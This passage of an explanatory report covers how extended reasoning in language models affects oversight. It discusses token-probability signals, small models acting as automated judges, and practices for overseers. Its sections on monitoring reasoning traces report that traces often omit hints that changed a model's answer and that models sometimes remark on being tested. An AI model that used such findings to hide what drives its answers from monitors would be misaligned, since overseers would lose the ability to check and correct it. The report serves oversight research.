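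Signals that don't rely on the model's self-reports, such as token probabilities, also need testing. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a high probability on the answer's tokens indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. An overseer who set a confidence threshold with reasoning off could therefore trust the wrong answers after turning it on.

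Agreement between repeated attempts can mislead too. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The models made fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking again.

Changes in uncertainty during a trace may be more informative than a single number at the end. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty tended to fall along both right and wrong traces, but in different ways, and that these differences strongly predicted whether answers to mathematical and logical questions were right. To use these differences, an overseer needs access to the model's probabilities, which a user reading a finished answer does not have.

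### Automated judges

Organisations that process thousands of answers often use another model to judge them. A larger reasoning budget can make such a judge better or worse. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, each with up to 14 billion parameters. The judges read a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. Thirteen of them worked under both a ten-token limit, enough for a quick verdict, and an 8,192-token limit.

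| Judge and task | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, school mathematics | 96.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.4% | 94.6% |

The mathematics judge made most of its new errors on solutions with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues think it followed the solution step by step and accepted the plausible parts instead of checking the result independently. The pronoun task was much harder to judge without working through the sentence.

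These changes were unusually large, but their direction often depended on the task. Eight of the 13 judges did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general questions with long reasoning. An organisation that tested its judge only on mathematics could therefore choose the wrong reasoning length for other tasks.

The prompt changed along with the budget. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the long prompt asked it to reason step by step. Part of the fall in mathematics may come from the step-by-step instruction. The reference answer also made quick verdicts easier, because the judge could compare two numbers. An overseer who does not know the answer cannot make that comparison, so the result is weak evidence for quick verdicts on new problems.

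Longer reasoning also made some judges more sensitive to instructions in the prompt. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points when it gave a quick verdict and by 11.9 points when it reasoned at length, because it started to reject correct solutions. Debate between judges also overturned right verdicts. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first and then criticised each other's reasoning, a copy with the right verdict abandoned it in 35–40% of cases. Accuracy after these debates was slightly lower than that of a single copy.

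### More text to inspect

The best argument for long reasoning is that it gives an overseer more to inspect. A trace may contain a false assumption or a sign of bad intent that the overseer couldn't find from the answer alone. This is useful even if the longer reasoning doesn't improve the answer.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested how well one model could detect misbehaviour and other behavioural properties in another by reading its reasoning trace. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model using more reasoning could match the ability of a larger model using less, and be easier to monitor, though this required more compute. Apollo Research's caution about its GPT-6 Astra results was also based partly on remarks in the traces about being tested.

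But a trace can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length was not a sign of greater openness.

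Both findings can hold, because a longer trace may be more likely to include a clue that a monitor can use and still omit an important influence. A clear sign of misconduct in a trace is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. An overseer should not take 20 pages of innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing else affected the answer.

Limited access to traces also reduces the benefit. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what seem to be summaries instead of full traces. A summary can omit the step an overseer needs to check. Even with full access, most people would need close to an hour to read a 16,000-token trace, and longer to check it. In practice, an automated monitor has to read most traces, and it may be swayed by a persuasive argument, as the mathematics judge was.

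### Practices for overseers

Some precautions follow directly from the experiments, while others are reasonable inferences that still need testing.

Overseers should record the model's initial answer before it deliberates further. Without this record, they cannot tell whether deliberation corrected an error, introduced one or made no difference. The record should state whether the answer is a no-thinking, candidate or forced answer. A no-thinking answer, collected in a separate run, usually takes the fewest resources. Keeping it out of the main prompt also prevents the model from anchoring on it, as Gemma did when its earlier choice was visible. The case for recording answers to measure revision is strong, but it is only an inference that seeing the record would help an overseer make better decisions about individual answers.

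For each type of task, overseers should use a sample of questions with known answers to count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. This practice has the strongest support, because calculating the break-even point requires both the correction rate and the damage rate. The sample must be large enough to detect losses. If a model spoils 5% of its right answers, a sample of 100 initially right answers will usually contain between one and nine losses. That range is too wide to tell whether the model's revisions are fairly safe or harmful.

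The same applies to automated judges, whose overall accuracy can hide which mistakes they make. When the three best judges in the *SLMJURY* tests gave quick verdicts, about 60–65% of their errors came from accepting wrong solutions. When people judge, they should see the initial and revised answers in the same format and at the same speed. The French voting results make this a sensible precaution, but those voters were comparing different models' answers, so its value for judging revisions is an inference.

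The evidence also directly supports testing several levels of reasoning effort, because the largest gains came at low effort on some tasks and near the top of the range on others. Testing only two settings, such as the ten and 8,192 tokens used for the small judges, cannot show where between them accuracy peaks. Overseers should run each test several times to allow for chance, and repeat the comparison whenever they change models.

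When an answer changes, the overseer should ask what justified the change. A useful reply identifies a calculation, a source or a misread detail that somebody can check. The overseer can find many of these changes automatically, but judging the reasons for them is harder. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study of sudden changes of approach, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of human readers, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

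A model asked to defend its new answer may simply produce a persuasive argument, so the overseer could also ask for the best case for the old answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. That experiment was small and did not involve revised answers, so using two-sided arguments to judge reversals remains untested.

Overseers should use an outside check, such as a calculation, a search of the original source or an independent expert, when a model reverses its answer without a checkable reason, including when it does so only because a user objected. The programming experiments with a reliable score support outside checks in general. Checking only unexplained reversals is an inference from those experiments, and it may not catch most errors. A specific reason can still be false, as in the brick-counting example,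 so overseers should also check a random sample of the reversals that came with good explanations, and some of the answers that never changed.
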